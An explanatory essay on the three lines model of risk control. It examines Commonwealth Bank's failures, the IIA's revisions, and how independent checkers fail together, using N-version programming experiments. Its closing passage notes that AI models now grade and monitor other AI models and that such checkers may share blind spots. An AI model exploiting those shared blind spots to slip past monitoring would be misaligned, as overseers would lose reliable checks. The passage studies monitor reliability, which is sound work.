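If three statistically independent lines each miss 10% of weaknesses, together they detect 99.9%. If managers fix only 60% of the weaknesses reported to them, about 40.1% of all weaknesses remain. Adding a fourth independent line would lower that to 40.0%, while raising the repair rate to 80% would lower it to about 20.1%. Even with independent lines, most of the bank's failures would come from weaknesses the lines had already reported.

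The bank's auditors found broad weaknesses, such as unclear ownership and inadequate repairs, but all three lines seem to have missed the specific fault behind the late reports for most of the time it existed. According to Banking Day, the bank reviewed and filed most of those reports only after AUSTRAC drew attention to them. The two kinds of failure are probably connected. If managers had responded to the 2013 audit by tracing each type of cash deposit through to AUSTRAC, they might have found the fault two years earlier.

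Detecting more issues can even slow the response to them. The chief executive had run a campaign encouraging staff to speak up, and Laker and colleagues report that staff identified 24% more issues in 2016. Interviewees said that many of the new entries were symptoms of the same few problems. Over the three years to June 2017, the bank's resolution time for serious issues rose from 200 to 275 days, which internal audit linked to the growing backlog. Some employees told the panel that they had stopped asking for money for risk projects because they expected nothing to happen, which suggests that staff may eventually report fewer problems if a bank keeps responding poorly.

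### Does "culture" explain the failure or rename it?

Laker and colleagues define culture as the norms of behaviour that determine how well people identify, discuss, escalate and act on risks. This definition makes it easy to argue in a circle. If the evidence for a weak culture is that the bank was slow to act on risks, calling culture the cause of the slowness adds nothing. A cultural explanation is useful only if someone can observe the culture separately from the failure, and the culture explains something that rules, budgets and staffing do not.

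Limits on executive authority, funding rules and a shortage of project capacity explain much of what went wrong more simply than culture does, and a less complacent group of executives would have faced them too. In 2015 internal audit found that about 64,000 unemployed customers had bought credit card insurance whose unemployment cover they could not use, but the bank did not announce the product's withdrawal until March 2018. The executive whose unit issued the insurance and the one whose unit sold it disagreed, and the Executive Committee had no authority to decide between them. The bank's funding rules also gave priority to risk projects only once a problem was both likely and serious. In 2014/15 the bank raised its project budget from about A$850 million to A$1.2 billion, but it could not carry out that many projects and cut the budget the next year.

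Culture is a more convincing explanation where people had the power to act and did not use it. No rule stopped the audit committee's members from asking for the full reports. The pay scheme allowed the bank to reduce bonuses for poor risk management, yet in 2015/16 it made no such reductions for staff at general manager level or above who had only partly met its standards. The next year, 1,027 employees across the bank had their bonuses reduced, up from 281. The panel thought media scrutiny after AUSTRAC's lawsuit might have prompted the change.

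One of the panel's case studies also counts against a purely structural explanation. Managers learned of control gaps in a single business unit in December 2011 but acted only after APRA required it a year later. They ended the repair project in January 2015, although internal audit had said some issues lacked enough evidence to be closed. They restarted it after a Red report that October, and the bank confirmed that the gaps were closed in March 2018. Confusion over which unit was responsible can't easily explain a delay of more than six years inside one unit, though a shortage of skilled staff might.

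Measuring attitudes before anyone knows the outcome would give better evidence. There is a little such evidence from 2014, when the Ethics Centre, an outside body working with the bank, reported that the bank referred to its values when "convenient", so not all the criticism is hindsight. A stronger test would be to survey every business unit and then see whether the more complacent ones took longer to fix serious problems than units with similar workloads and staffing. The bank could also have given the Executive Committee the power to settle disputes while changing nothing else. If the delays had then disappeared, the missing authority would have been the main cause, but if members had still avoided each other's business, a shared norm would be more likely.

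Some of the panel's explanations look less general when compared with other periods and other banks. Executives described the bank before 2011 as combative and internally competitive, but the panel's list of scandals begins with the mis-selling of loans in 2008. Too much collegiality may explain the slow response on money laundering, but it cannot explain those earlier failures. The bank's exceptional profits are also an incomplete explanation. APRA later asked 36 banks, insurers and pension trustees to assess themselves, and imposed extra capital requirements on National Australia Bank for similar weaknesses, as FX News Group's *Australian regulator removes NAB’s operational risk capital add-on* reports. APRA did the same to Westpac, another large bank. These banks had all enjoyed the same long period of economic growth, so complacency may have been common to the industry. But the same regulator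 judged all three, after learning from an inquiry to look for cultural problems.

Shared culture was therefore probably a cause of the failures in the board's committees and in pay decisions. It is a weaker explanation for the Executive Committee's deadlocks and the shortage of project staff, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

### What the bank had to change

APRA published the inquiry's report on 1 May 2018. The bank had already signed an enforceable undertaking, a legally binding promise to deal with the findings, and it accepted all 35 recommendations. According to Commonwealth Bank (2018), the bank had 60 days to produce a plan naming an executive responsible for each action. An independent reviewer would report to APRA every three months.

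Most of the panel's recommendations were more about responding to problems than detecting them. The panel wanted the audit committee to question the managers responsible for serious findings and hold them to deadlines. It called for an executive committee on non-financial risks and more independence for the risk officers inside each business. It also wanted the board risk committee to approve any decision to appoint or remove the head of compliance. Finally, it asked senior leaders to reflect more on their own conduct and to give and accept criticism, changes that are harder for a reviewer to verify.

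APRA also added A$1 billion to the capital the bank had to hold against operational risk. Capital is shareholder funding that absorbs losses, and holding more of it tends to reduce shareholders' returns. The sum was modest for a bank of this size. Commonwealth Bank (2022) calculated that releasing the last A$500 million raised its main capital ratio by 0.15 percentage points. But unlike a fine, the requirement would last until the bank had satisfied APRA, so further delay had a financial cost.

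APRA halved the addition in November 2020 but warned that "a substantial body of work" remained before the improvements would be fully embedded (Kavanagh, *APRA cuts CBA's capital add-on*). The bank finished its plan in September 2021. The independent reviewer, the consultancy Promontory, concluded that the bank had addressed the weaknesses, its board and executives had improved their oversight and challenge, and responsibility for risks was clearer (summarised in Kavanagh, *CBA completes remedial action plan*). After its own further checks, APRA removed the remaining A$500 million on 30 September 2022.

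APRA's decision is good evidence that the bank carried out the programme. It is weaker evidence about the role of culture, because within a few years the bank had also changed its chair and chief executive, its committees' duties, its pay rules and the size of its risk department. Any of these changes could have made the bank quicker to act on an audit report.

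## Why the Institute of Internal Auditors dropped the word "defence"

In 2016 a senior leader at Commonwealth Bank drew on the model's old name, the "three lines of defence", to object to punishing staff for a bad audit. If audit is a "line of defence", a problem that the auditors catch can look like one the bank has already stopped. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) removed "defence" from the name in 2020, but mostly for reasons other than critics' concern that the word misled boards. One of its reasons was that the lines were too separate, which is almost the opposite of the complaint that they fail together.

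### From the 2013 paper to the 2026 statement

The IIA adapted its first version of the model from guidance that European federations of risk managers and internal auditors published in 2010, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary by the risk software company Protecht. In *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), the IIA reasoned that one line might be enough in a perfect world, but a single line often proves inadequate, so management sets up others as backups. The IIA thought risk management was normally strongest with three "separate and clearly identified" lines, and it let firms count regulators and external auditors as additional ones.

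The IIA acknowledged that second-line risk and compliance departments "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to the board, because they belong to management and may help design the controls they monitor. It also said the lines should share information to avoid gaps and duplicated work, but that firms should not combine or coordinate them in a way that "compromises their effectiveness".

The IIA announced a review in December 2018 and published a draft for comment in June 2019, as Kutler (2019) recounts in *Comments Invited on Three Lines of Defense Update*. Radical Compliance's *IIA Proposes Three Lines Update* (2019) notes that the draft discusses "blurred lines" at length. Many firms ask internal auditors to help design risk management tools. Purists reject this practice, but the IIA was willing to accept it as long as everyone understood the arrangement.

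The IIA published the Three Lines Model on 20 July 2020. Jenitha John, the IIA's senior vice chair, led the working group that completed the revision, according to Compliance Week's *Comparing the IIA's new 'Three Lines Model' to the old one*. On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced the 2020 text with a Statement of Position written mainly for boards. Protecht finds the statement not "materially different" from the 2020 model, apart from a longer discussion of coordination, reliance and overlapping roles.

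| IIA document | Separation of the lines | Coordination between the lines |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 position paper | Three separate lines, though small organisations may combine some | Share information, but not in a way that weakens a line |
| 2019 exposure draft | Flexible, with overlapping roles | Auditors may help build risk management if everyone understands the arrangement |
| 2020 Three Lines Model | First- and second-line roles may be blended, but internal audit stays independent of management | Regular collaboration to avoid duplication, overlap and gaps |
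| 2026 Statement of Position | Same core structure, with safeguards if the chief auditor takes on second-line work | Reliance between lines and integrated assurance |

The 2020 text has no direct equivalent of the 2013 warning about too much coordination. Instead, the IIA set out specific protections for internal audit, which cover fewer of the ways coordination can go wrong.

### The castle under siege

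The word "defence" suggests a castle under siege, where an enemy from outside meets one wall after another, each with a fresh garrison. A speech from CAFRAL (2026), a research and training centre backed by India's central bank, links the renaming to this image of something "infiltrating layers sequentially".

Many of a company's worst dangers start inside it. Managers at Wells Fargo set the sales targets, and traders at JPMorgan built up the losing positions. In such cases, the first line is supposed to defend the company but is also most of the threat. The word "defence" better fits risks from outsiders, such as hackers and thieves. The money launderers at Commonwealth Bank were also outsiders, although they used deposit machines the bank had installed.

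The lines also do much of their work at the same time. While a bank sells its savings deposit, traders hedge the guarantee, risk officers watch the sales cap and auditors may be testing both. Some of the work is sequential, since the validation team tests the pricing model before the launch and the auditors come later. But an auditor can examine anything in the bank, unlike soldiers on an inner wall, who meet only the attackers who got past the outer one. People who work at the same time can also influence each other, so an auditor may hear the traders' explanation before she has looked at any trades.

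The fresh garrison is the most misleading part of the image. Rested soldiers with their own weapons have a good chance of holding the inner wall even if the outer one has just fallen. For the lines to resemble them, the third would have to be as likely to catch a product the first two missed as any other product. The invented bank's third line relied on the same misleading price history as the others, and it missed almost every product the first two had missed. The image also places the threat outside the castle, while a bank's risks can come from people who work for the same employer as the staff checking them.

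Critics infer from the image that the old name misled boards, which is plausible but untested. Researchers could test this by telling company directors that two lines have missed a dangerous product and asking how likely the third is to catch it. If directors who saw the old name gave higher estimates than those who saw the new one, that would suggest the word "defence" affects their judgement.

The word "defence" implies an enemy, and the old name doesn't make clear whether that enemy is risk or the business itself. Taken literally, the name counts the sales staff among the defenders, so the whole organisation is fighting risk. In practice, though, a risk officer who caps sales of the deposit is restraining the sales staff, who may well see her as the opponent. An organisation that treats all risk as an enemy may turn down good business. Checkers who treat the business as an enemy may lose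 its cooperation, but if they stop seeing any conflict, they may also stop challenging it.

### Value, rigidity and silos

The IIA objected most openly to treating risk as an enemy. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the IIA's Naohiro Mouri said at the launch of the review that "risk goes beyond defense", because uncertainty creates opportunities as well as dangers. Radical Compliance's *IIA Unveils New Three Lines Model* likewise says the IIA changed the name in response to critics who thought "defense" made people concentrate on reducing risk. In 2020 the IIA advised organisations to focus on how risk management helps create value as well as protect it. A bank interested only in defence would never sell the savings deposit, even if customers wanted it and hedges covered most of the cost.

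Compliance Week's *IIA seeks comments on update to Three Lines model* reported that the main criticism of the model was that it was too restrictive or limiting. Conference slides from GLC Europe reproduce a longer list of criticisms from an IIA paper. The word "lines" suggested silos and boundaries that no one could cross. The model did not seem flexible enough for small organisations and the public sector, and the old diagram showed the board floating above the company. The model also restricted internal auditors, "as if saying 'you can't do that, you are third line'".

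The IIA represents internal auditors, and looser boundaries between the lines allow them to take on more work. Protecht's commentator, who has run risk departments, notes that a less charitable reader could see the 2026 documents as a way to expand internal audit into the second line's territory. The IIA's arguments may still be right, but this is a reason to check whether the same flexibility would help the boards that rely on the auditors.

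The IIA did not give correlated failure as a reason in the 2013 paper or the 2020 text, and it does not appear in the list of criticisms. People who complain of silos think the lines share too little information, while people who worry about correlated failure think they share too many figures, assumptions and bosses. Both can be right about the same company. At Wells Fargo, departments failed to combine their evidence, yet the same division's leaders influenced both the second and third lines. A company that treats silos as its only problem will keep adding connections, including some that can spread errors.

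The IIA nevertheless conceded several of the critics' points in 2020. It said it had kept the word "lines" only because people knew it. The lines stand for roles rather than parts of an organisation chart, and their numbering does not mean they act in order. Second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", even if the chief risk officer reports directly to the board.

The 2013 diagram shows the three lines as separate columns. In the 2020 diagram, the first and second lines share a box labelled management, and internal audit has its own. The new diagram therefore shows two parties reporting to the board, where a board might have assumed it had three independent barriers. The IIA also allows one person to hold first- and second-line roles, and when that happens a single mistake can make both lines fail.

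These concessions all concern organisational independence. The IIA tells boards that internal audit's assurance carries "the highest degree of objectivity and confidence" because auditors are independent of management. That is reasonable where the concern is pressure from managers, but auditors and managers may still have started from the same wrong figure.

### Coordination can close a gap or spread one

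In 2020 the IIA asked the lines to align their activities through communication, cooperation and collaboration. In 2026 it went further and recommended integrated assurance, which its new statement calls "a more mature form of coordination" but does not require. In *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a newsletter for boards, the IIA explains that internal audit, risk management and compliance keep their own roles but share what they learn, coordinate their reports and give the board a combined view. The newsletter cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals. Only 9% reported a mature programme, and 60% of organisations had not begun or were at an early stage, so many companies have yet to decide what they will share.

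Better coordination would have helped at Commonwealth Bank, where the audit committee did not formally refer a critical money-laundering report to the risk committee. But the bank's risk and audit functions also wrote a reassuring joint paper, which shows the danger of a combined opinion.

Integrated assurance usually needs a common taxonomy, a single list of risk categories with agreed definitions. Protecht thinks it makes little sense to keep two completely separate lists, particularly if the board wants one combined report. A board cannot easily combine findings that one department sorts by process and another by subsidiary. But a shared list can lead everyone to miss the same risk. If the list puts the savings deposit under "deposits", which bankers think of as safe, the risk department and the auditors may both give the stock-market guarantee little attention.

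A hypothetical example shows when a shared list helps. Suppose a company faces 100 risks, and its controls over all of them are faulty. The second and third lines each check 80 of the risks, chosen independently. Both lines then check 64 of them, only one line checks 32, and nobody checks the remaining four. If each check misses a fault 10% of the time, and the misses are independent, about 7.8 faults get through: 0.64 from the risks both lines check, 3.2 from those only one line checks, and four from those nobody checks.

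Now suppose the lines plan together from one list and still make 160 checks in total. They can check every risk once and use the remaining checks to look at some risks again.

| How the lines plan | Total checks | Risks nobody checks | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 160 | 4 | 7.8 |
| Together, from a complete list | 160 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Together, from a list that omits two risks | 160 | 2 | 6.2 |
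| Together, from a list that omits five risks | 160 | 5 | 8.7 |
| Together, from a complete list, with no second checks | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

With the same number of checks, shared planning is better if the shared list omits fewer than four risks, the number that the separate plans left unchecked. The comparison makes separate planning look better than it is, because auditors and risk officers with similar training will tend to overlook the same risks even if they never speak to each other. There is therefore a good case for shared planning if the company spends the time it saves on further checks.

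Companies may instead want to save the money. In the bottom row, the company has a perfect list but has stopped checking anything twice, and more faults get through than under the uncoordinated plans. *The Three Lines Intertwined* (Tarshish, Wallace and Ciancimino, 2025) lists less redundancy among the benefits of combined assurance. Nuclear engineers use "redundancy" for the spare equipment they install on purpose. A second check is wasteful if it repeats the first on the same sample with the same method, because it will probably miss the same faults. Replacing it with a different check, such as tracing a few transactions from start to finish, is often better than dropping it.

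### When one line accepts another's results

Reliance goes beyond joint planning, because one line uses another's work in place of its own checking. Under the IIA's professional standards, chief auditors must coordinate with other providers of assurance and consider relying on them. ECIIA's *Internal Audit Reliance Strategy in the Banking Industry* (2026), from the banking committee of the European confederation of internal audit institutes, describes how this might change a bank's audits:

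- Auditors examine an area less often if second-line reviews have found strong controls there.
- Auditors skip the testing of a control that another department has already tested, although they may still assess its design.
- Auditors let the second line confirm that managers have fixed a problem, except for the most sensitive ones.

When auditors rely on the second line's work, more faults can be missed even if the second line is competent. Suppose the second line and the auditors each miss 10% of faulty controls, and their misses are statistically independent. If both test every control, together they miss 1%. If the auditors test only half the controls and accept the second line's results for the rest, the combined miss rate rises to 5.5%, the average of 1% for the half they test and 10% for the half they don't.

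ECIIA suggests that banks could let auditors skip tests only for controls over low or moderate risks. This may be a good trade, since auditors would miss more small problems but have more time for large ones, but it depends on knowing which risks are small. ECIIA also recommends that the lines use the same method, or at least the same scale, to score risks. If that method underrates a risk, the second line will probably check it lightly, and the auditors will have a reason to rely on that check.

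Before relying on another department, the auditors should assess its independence, competence, methods and communication. These requirements are sensible, and ECIIA advises against relying on a second line that is immature or poorly resourced, which would have ruled out Commonwealth Bank's understaffed compliance department. But the requirements concern how good the other department is, not whether it would miss the same things as the auditors. ECIIA even wants the department's work to lead to "consistent conclusions". Agreement is reassuring if two groups have worked from different evidence, but it offers very little reassurance if both have used the traders' prices, as JPMorgan's reviewers largely did.

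Reliance can also be circular. ECIIA notes that the second line and the auditors may use each other's findings, and that supervisors may rely on the auditors too. In many banks the auditors review evidence of repairs before it goes to the European Central Bank. Suppose the risk department lowers its risk rating of the savings deposit because an audit found no problems, and the auditors then postpone their next visit because of the lower rating. After a few rounds the board may have several reassuring reports that all rest on one old test. A simple precaution is to record, beside each conclusion, who last examined the underlying transactions and when.

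ECIIA recognises part of this danger. It warns that poorly managed reliance can "weaken independent judgement" and cause auditors to miss emerging risks, and it says the head of internal audit remains accountable for conclusions borrowed from others. It also wants auditors to tell the board's audit committee which work they have relied on. This would let directors ask for a new test where too many conclusions share a source.

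Such questions matter more now that the IIA has changed its definition of assurance. In 2020 it defined assurance as "independent confirmation and confidence". The 2024 edition of the model defines it as a statement intended to increase stakeholders' confidence when compared with established criteria. The new definition fits the IIA's practice better, since the IIA already described management's reports on itself as assurance. But a director who hears that all three lines have given assurance can no longer infer from the definition that any of them checked independently.

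### The reply that independence is not isolation

The IIA answers worries about coordination by saying that "independence does not imply isolation". Auditors who never talk to managers will not understand the business, and may spend months on controls that no longer matter. The IIA's *New research highlights increased synergy between internal audit and risk management* calls structured collaboration between the two "no longer optional". The argument is sound but incomplete. Several of Société Générale's control departments asked about Jérôme Kerviel's trades and accepted his lies, partly because they did not know enough to challenge him.

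The IIA's 2020 model also includes safeguards. The chief auditor answers to the board, which hires and fires that person, approves the audit plan and can meet the auditors without management. Auditors must have access to all the people and data they need. They must not make management's decisions, and they should not give assurance on anything they have recently been responsible for. If the board wants that assurance, a qualified third party should provide it. In 2026 the IIA reaffirmed that extra safeguards are necessary when a chief auditor takes on second-line duties.

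These rules protect auditors from pressure and from reviewing their own work. At Wells Fargo, an executive edited audit findings about her own division, which would plainly break the rule against interference. The rules do less to stop auditors from depending on the same evidence as the second line. The right of access helps most, because it lets auditors get the original records instead of the second line's summary. But the newer emphasis on reliance encourages them to use the summary when the second line seems reliable, which saves time.

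The newsletter reports that 80% of the professionals surveyed for the Internal Audit Foundation's *Collaboration Without Compromise* saw the responsibilities shared by the second and third lines as no risk to internal audit's independence. These professionals are well placed to notice a manager who interferes, but not an assumption they share with the people they check, because a shared assumption feels like a fact to the people who hold it. The traders, validators and auditors at the invented bank would all have sincerely said that they had reached their own conclusions.

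In their public accounts of the 2026 statement, the IIA, Protecht, IIA Nederland (*The IIA publishes updated Statements of Position*, 2026) and Mims (*The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, 2026) all call for coordination and offer reassurance about independence. None of them raises the possibility that lines with common plans and information will miss the same things. Mims comes closest, remarking that second-line staff need enough separation from the first line to spot patterns and emerging risks.

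### A case for some opposition

The 2020 text describes internal audit as a "trusted advisor and strategic partner". An auditor who wants managers to invite him back has a reason to soften a finding, and the word "partner" makes this easier to justify. Paul McLinko, who directed the Wells Fargo audits that an executive helped edit, also wanted to be a partner. The IIA did not intend this kind of partnership, and it still includes "challenge" among the second line's duties.

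Britain's Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, in its policy paper *The three lines of defence*, puts more weight on helping the board challenge management. It warns that internal audit can be "fatally undermined" in that task if it is in the wrong position in the organisation. Protecht favours coordination and sells software for it, but also argues that the lines should keep their different purposes.

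Opposition can reduce correlated failure because opponents look for different evidence, as JPMorgan's trading partners did when they disputed its prices. An auditor asked to find the best argument against a product will probably look for facts its designers left out, while one who has agreed to help launch it will more naturally look for ways to fix small faults.

The drawback of adversarial checking is that people hide things from opponents. A first line that already chooses what its risk managers see may show a hostile risk department even less. Adversarial checking works best if the checkers can get the records without the business's goodwill. JPMorgan's trading partners could do this because they held the other side of the same contracts, but a compliance officer who learns of most problems through conversations usually depends on that goodwill.

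A company can have its lines cooperate on access without requiring them to agree on conclusions. The lines could plan together, so that no risk goes unexamined, and give each other the original records. Each would then write down its opinion before reading the other's, and the board would see both, along with any disagreement. This is compatible with ECIIA's advice that teams using a common scoring method need not reach the same score. The arrangement takes more work than a single joint paper, so a company might keep it for its largest risks.

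### The regulators who kept the old name

Many regulators still write "defence". The Central Bank of the UAE requires banks to use the "three lines of defence" approach to operational risk, and the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Senior Management* (2014) uses the same phrase. The Basel Committee also used it in its 2011 principles on operational risk and its 2015 principles on corporate governance. ECIIA kept the old name in its June 2026 paper on European banks. Protecht reports that the Reserve Bank of New Zealand has moved to the new name in draft guidance published in 2026.

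The name seems to make little difference to what a bank must set up, since regulators ask for the same three functions under either one. The Basel Committee accepted in 2011 that the formality of the lines would vary from bank to bank. *The three lines of defence*, a trade editorial, complained that regulators had since become too prescriptive and warned that banks might concentrate on style instead of substance.

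Bahrain's rule still uses the old name, but it also requires banks to be able to demonstrate that the approach "is operating satisfactorily". Records of what each line caught and missed would demonstrate this better than an organisation chart. If the auditors rarely found anything the other two lines had missed, the bank would need to find out whether there was little left to find or whether all three lines were looking in the same places.

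## Separately built checkers that make the same mistakes

A bank can rarely find out whether its auditors would have missed the same things as its risk officers, because most cases come up only once and nobody knows the right answer at the time. Software engineers can run many separately written programs on the same million inputs and count how often several fail on the same input. John Knight and Nancy Leveson did this with 27 programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Leveson, an engineer, later criticised the Swiss cheese model.

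They were testing N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions then run side by side, and if they disagree, the system uses the majority's answer. Airbus already had a two-version system controlling the wing flaps of its A310, and Swedish railways used one for signals. Estimates of the benefit assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. A board makes the same assumption when it treats lines with separate bosses as statistically independent.

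### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The program was part of a simple anti-missile system. It had to read simulated radar reflections, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was whether a set of reflections would fit inside a circle of a given size. Researchers had used the problem in an earlier experiment, so Knight and Leveson could remove ambiguities from the specification before they began.

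The programmers were graduate students and advanced undergraduates, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote one version and could consult reference books but not the other programmers. To enter the experiment, a version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each version so that the tests would not filter out the mistakes the versions had in common.

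They then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million inputs represented about 20 years of use, assuming an unusual radar event every ten minutes.

The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on about 1% of inputs, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 127 expected at these rates if the failures had been statistically independent.

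| Versions that failed on the same input | Inputs expected under independence | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | Fewer than 1 | 704 |

Knight and Leveson tested independence by comparing the gap between 1,255 and the predicted number with the variation expected by chance. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

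Versions written at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so bad habits shared by students at one university do not explain the result. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all 323. If the two had failed independently at the same rates, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

The programs contained 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Faults confined to one version included ordinary slips, such as using the wrong variable. The shared faults were usually subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. Others had to check whether three points lay on a straight line and overlooked one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused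 either mistake. They suggested that compilers and tests may catch most random slips, so the faults that remain are disproportionately misunderstandings that people share.

### How much a second version still helped

The published counts also make it possible to calculate how every pair and trio of versions would have performed. The table gives the averages.

| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs, observed | Failures expected under independence |
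|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 702 |
| Two versions, both fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three versions, at least two fail | 37 | 1.1 |

An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failures of a pair or trio by a factor of more than 30. But a second version would still have been right, on average, on about 98% of the inputs that the first got wrong. The experiment is a strong reason not to multiply failure rates, but it hardly justifies doing without a second checker.

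Individual groups of versions differed widely from the averages. In their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions. The pair from Virginia and Irvine that shared 323 failures was no more reliable than its better member alone. An organisation has only one set of checkers, and without records of their joint failures it cannot know whether that set is a good one.

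### The dispute over the experiment

The most persistent critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Nearly five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson answered these critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the criticisms at length.

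The critics said that experiments at UCLA had produced different results. In one, the researchers found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting six versions. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two programs can fail on the same input due to different faults, even faults in unrelated parts of the code. They said the UCLA team had not tested whether failures were independent, but a NASA-led group had since tested this with programs developed by a method much like UCLA's, and had also rejected independence. One of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to that group and co-wrote its paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

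Avizienis also blamed a "casual programming process" and the use of "classroom programmers". The failure rates don't support the charge of poor quality, since Knight and Leveson's versions were much more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with comparable published figures. Knight and Leveson argued that their programmers also had more freedom to differ. Their specification was six pages long and left the methods open, whereas UCLA's was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms.

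Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the faulty versions make similar errors. If they are wrong in different ways, there is no majority and the system produces no answer. Knight and Leveson responded that failing to produce an answer is also a failure, which is clearly right for an aircraft in flight. Joseph's distinction matters more for organisations, because a company can often delay a decision when two reviewers disagree, but it gets no warning when both approve the same bad product.

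Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, mainly because they had claimed so little. They concluded only that independence did not hold for this program, and their critics produced no test that contradicted them. However, nobody had shown how professional teams would do on a large system, and the longest student program was only about 1,000 lines. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose faults coincided with those in a program by a student with no such experience, but that is a single case.

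### Why isolation does not produce independence

The 27 programmers did not copy from each other, so something about the problem must have led them to the same failures. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a 1985 NASA memorandum by Eckhardt and Lee, had already shown mathematically how this could happen.

Imagine all the programs that competent people might write to a given specification. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it. An easy input might defeat one program in a thousand and a hard one half of them. Now choose two programs at random, with no contact between their authors. On a given input, the chance that both fail is θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), exactly as independence requires. But the input also varies, so the overall chance of joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs:

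E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate, and its square is the rate at which both programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. It is positive whenever some of the inputs that occur are harder than others, so two programs chosen in this way will then fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

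The same reasoning applies to any checkers drawn from the same pool of people. Suppose each checker misses 1% of the dangerous products that are easy to spot and 50% of those that are hard to spot, and 10% are hard to spot. Each checker's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%. If two checkers' misses were independent, both would miss 0.059 × 0.059, or about 0.35%, of dangerous products. But because they find the same products hard to spot, both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5%, about seven times as many.

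*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) explains that if one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood's example is aircraft control software, which is harder to write for a landing in violent, shifting winds than for level flight in good weather. In the invented example, about 85% of the cases the first checker misses are hard ones. The second checker therefore misses about 43% of the cases the first one misses, compared with 5.9% of all cases.

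The earlier calculation for the bank, in which each line fell for a misleading price history half the time, is a special case of Eckhardt and Lee's result with two levels of difficulty. The general result is more troubling because it doesn't require the lines to share a spreadsheet, boss or bonus. If auditors and risk officers all find complex guarantees hard to value, they will tend to miss the same bad guarantee even if they have never met.

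Adding more checkers of the same kind still helps, but much more slowly than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations of programs, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but it would take 17 when some inputs are harder than others to the degree Eckhardt and Lee assumed.

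A majority vote can even make an error more likely. If 60% of competent reviewers would get a case wrong, one reviewer chosen at random is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time, and a majority of 21 more than 80% of the time. An organisation can avoid this by letting any single reviewer stop a decision, but it will get more false alarms.

The theory describes averages over programs that nobody has written, and a company with two reviewers cannot work out θ for its own cases. Littlewood and colleagues therefore conclude that we cannot assume two versions are independent and have to measure the dependence between them.

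### Checkers that struggle with different cases

If the trouble is that everyone finds the same cases hard, it should help to choose checkers who find different cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that people develop by deliberately different methods. A method might be a programming language, a way of testing or a whole approach to design. With θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B, the chance of joint failure becomes

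E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same cases and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Because a covariance can be negative, unlike a variance, two checkers could in principle fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

The table continues the earlier example. The first checker always misses 5.9% of cases, and only the second one changes.

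| Second checker | Cases both miss |
|---|---|
| Finds the same cases hard | 2.5% |
| Finds half of the same cases hard, and as many others | 1.3% |
| Misses 12% of cases, whatever their difficulty | 0.7% |
| Finds none of the same cases hard, but as many others | 0.1% |

The third row shows that adding a less accurate checker can work better than adding a more accurate one. The second checker in that row misses twice as many cases as the first, but its mistakes are unrelated to what the first finds hard, so together they miss less than a third as many as a matched pair. A company may therefore choose badly if it hires the most accurate second reviewer without checking what that reviewer gets wrong.

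Checkers that complement each other are difficult to find. In a review, Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller estimated the correlation for programs from two experiments. It was positive in the data from Virginia and Irvine but negative in the other data set, which came from an experiment with deliberately planted errors that Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. Managers seldom know which cases a method handles badly, so they usually have to guess whether two methods will complement each other.

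Forcing people to work differently also has drawbacks. Airbus used different software versions in the flight controls of its A320 family. Boeing decided against this for its 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers, who catch each other's misunderstandings of what the aircraft needs. Risk managers face the same choice when they decide how closely the second line should work with the first.

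### AI models that check AI models

Writing many versions of a program used to be too expensive for most purposes. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made it cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the idea again. Developers also use these models for much of the checking, with one model grading another's answers, reviewing its code or monitoring what it does. If every version or review comes from a single model, they will vary much less than the work of Knight and Leveson's 27 students, who at least had different educations.

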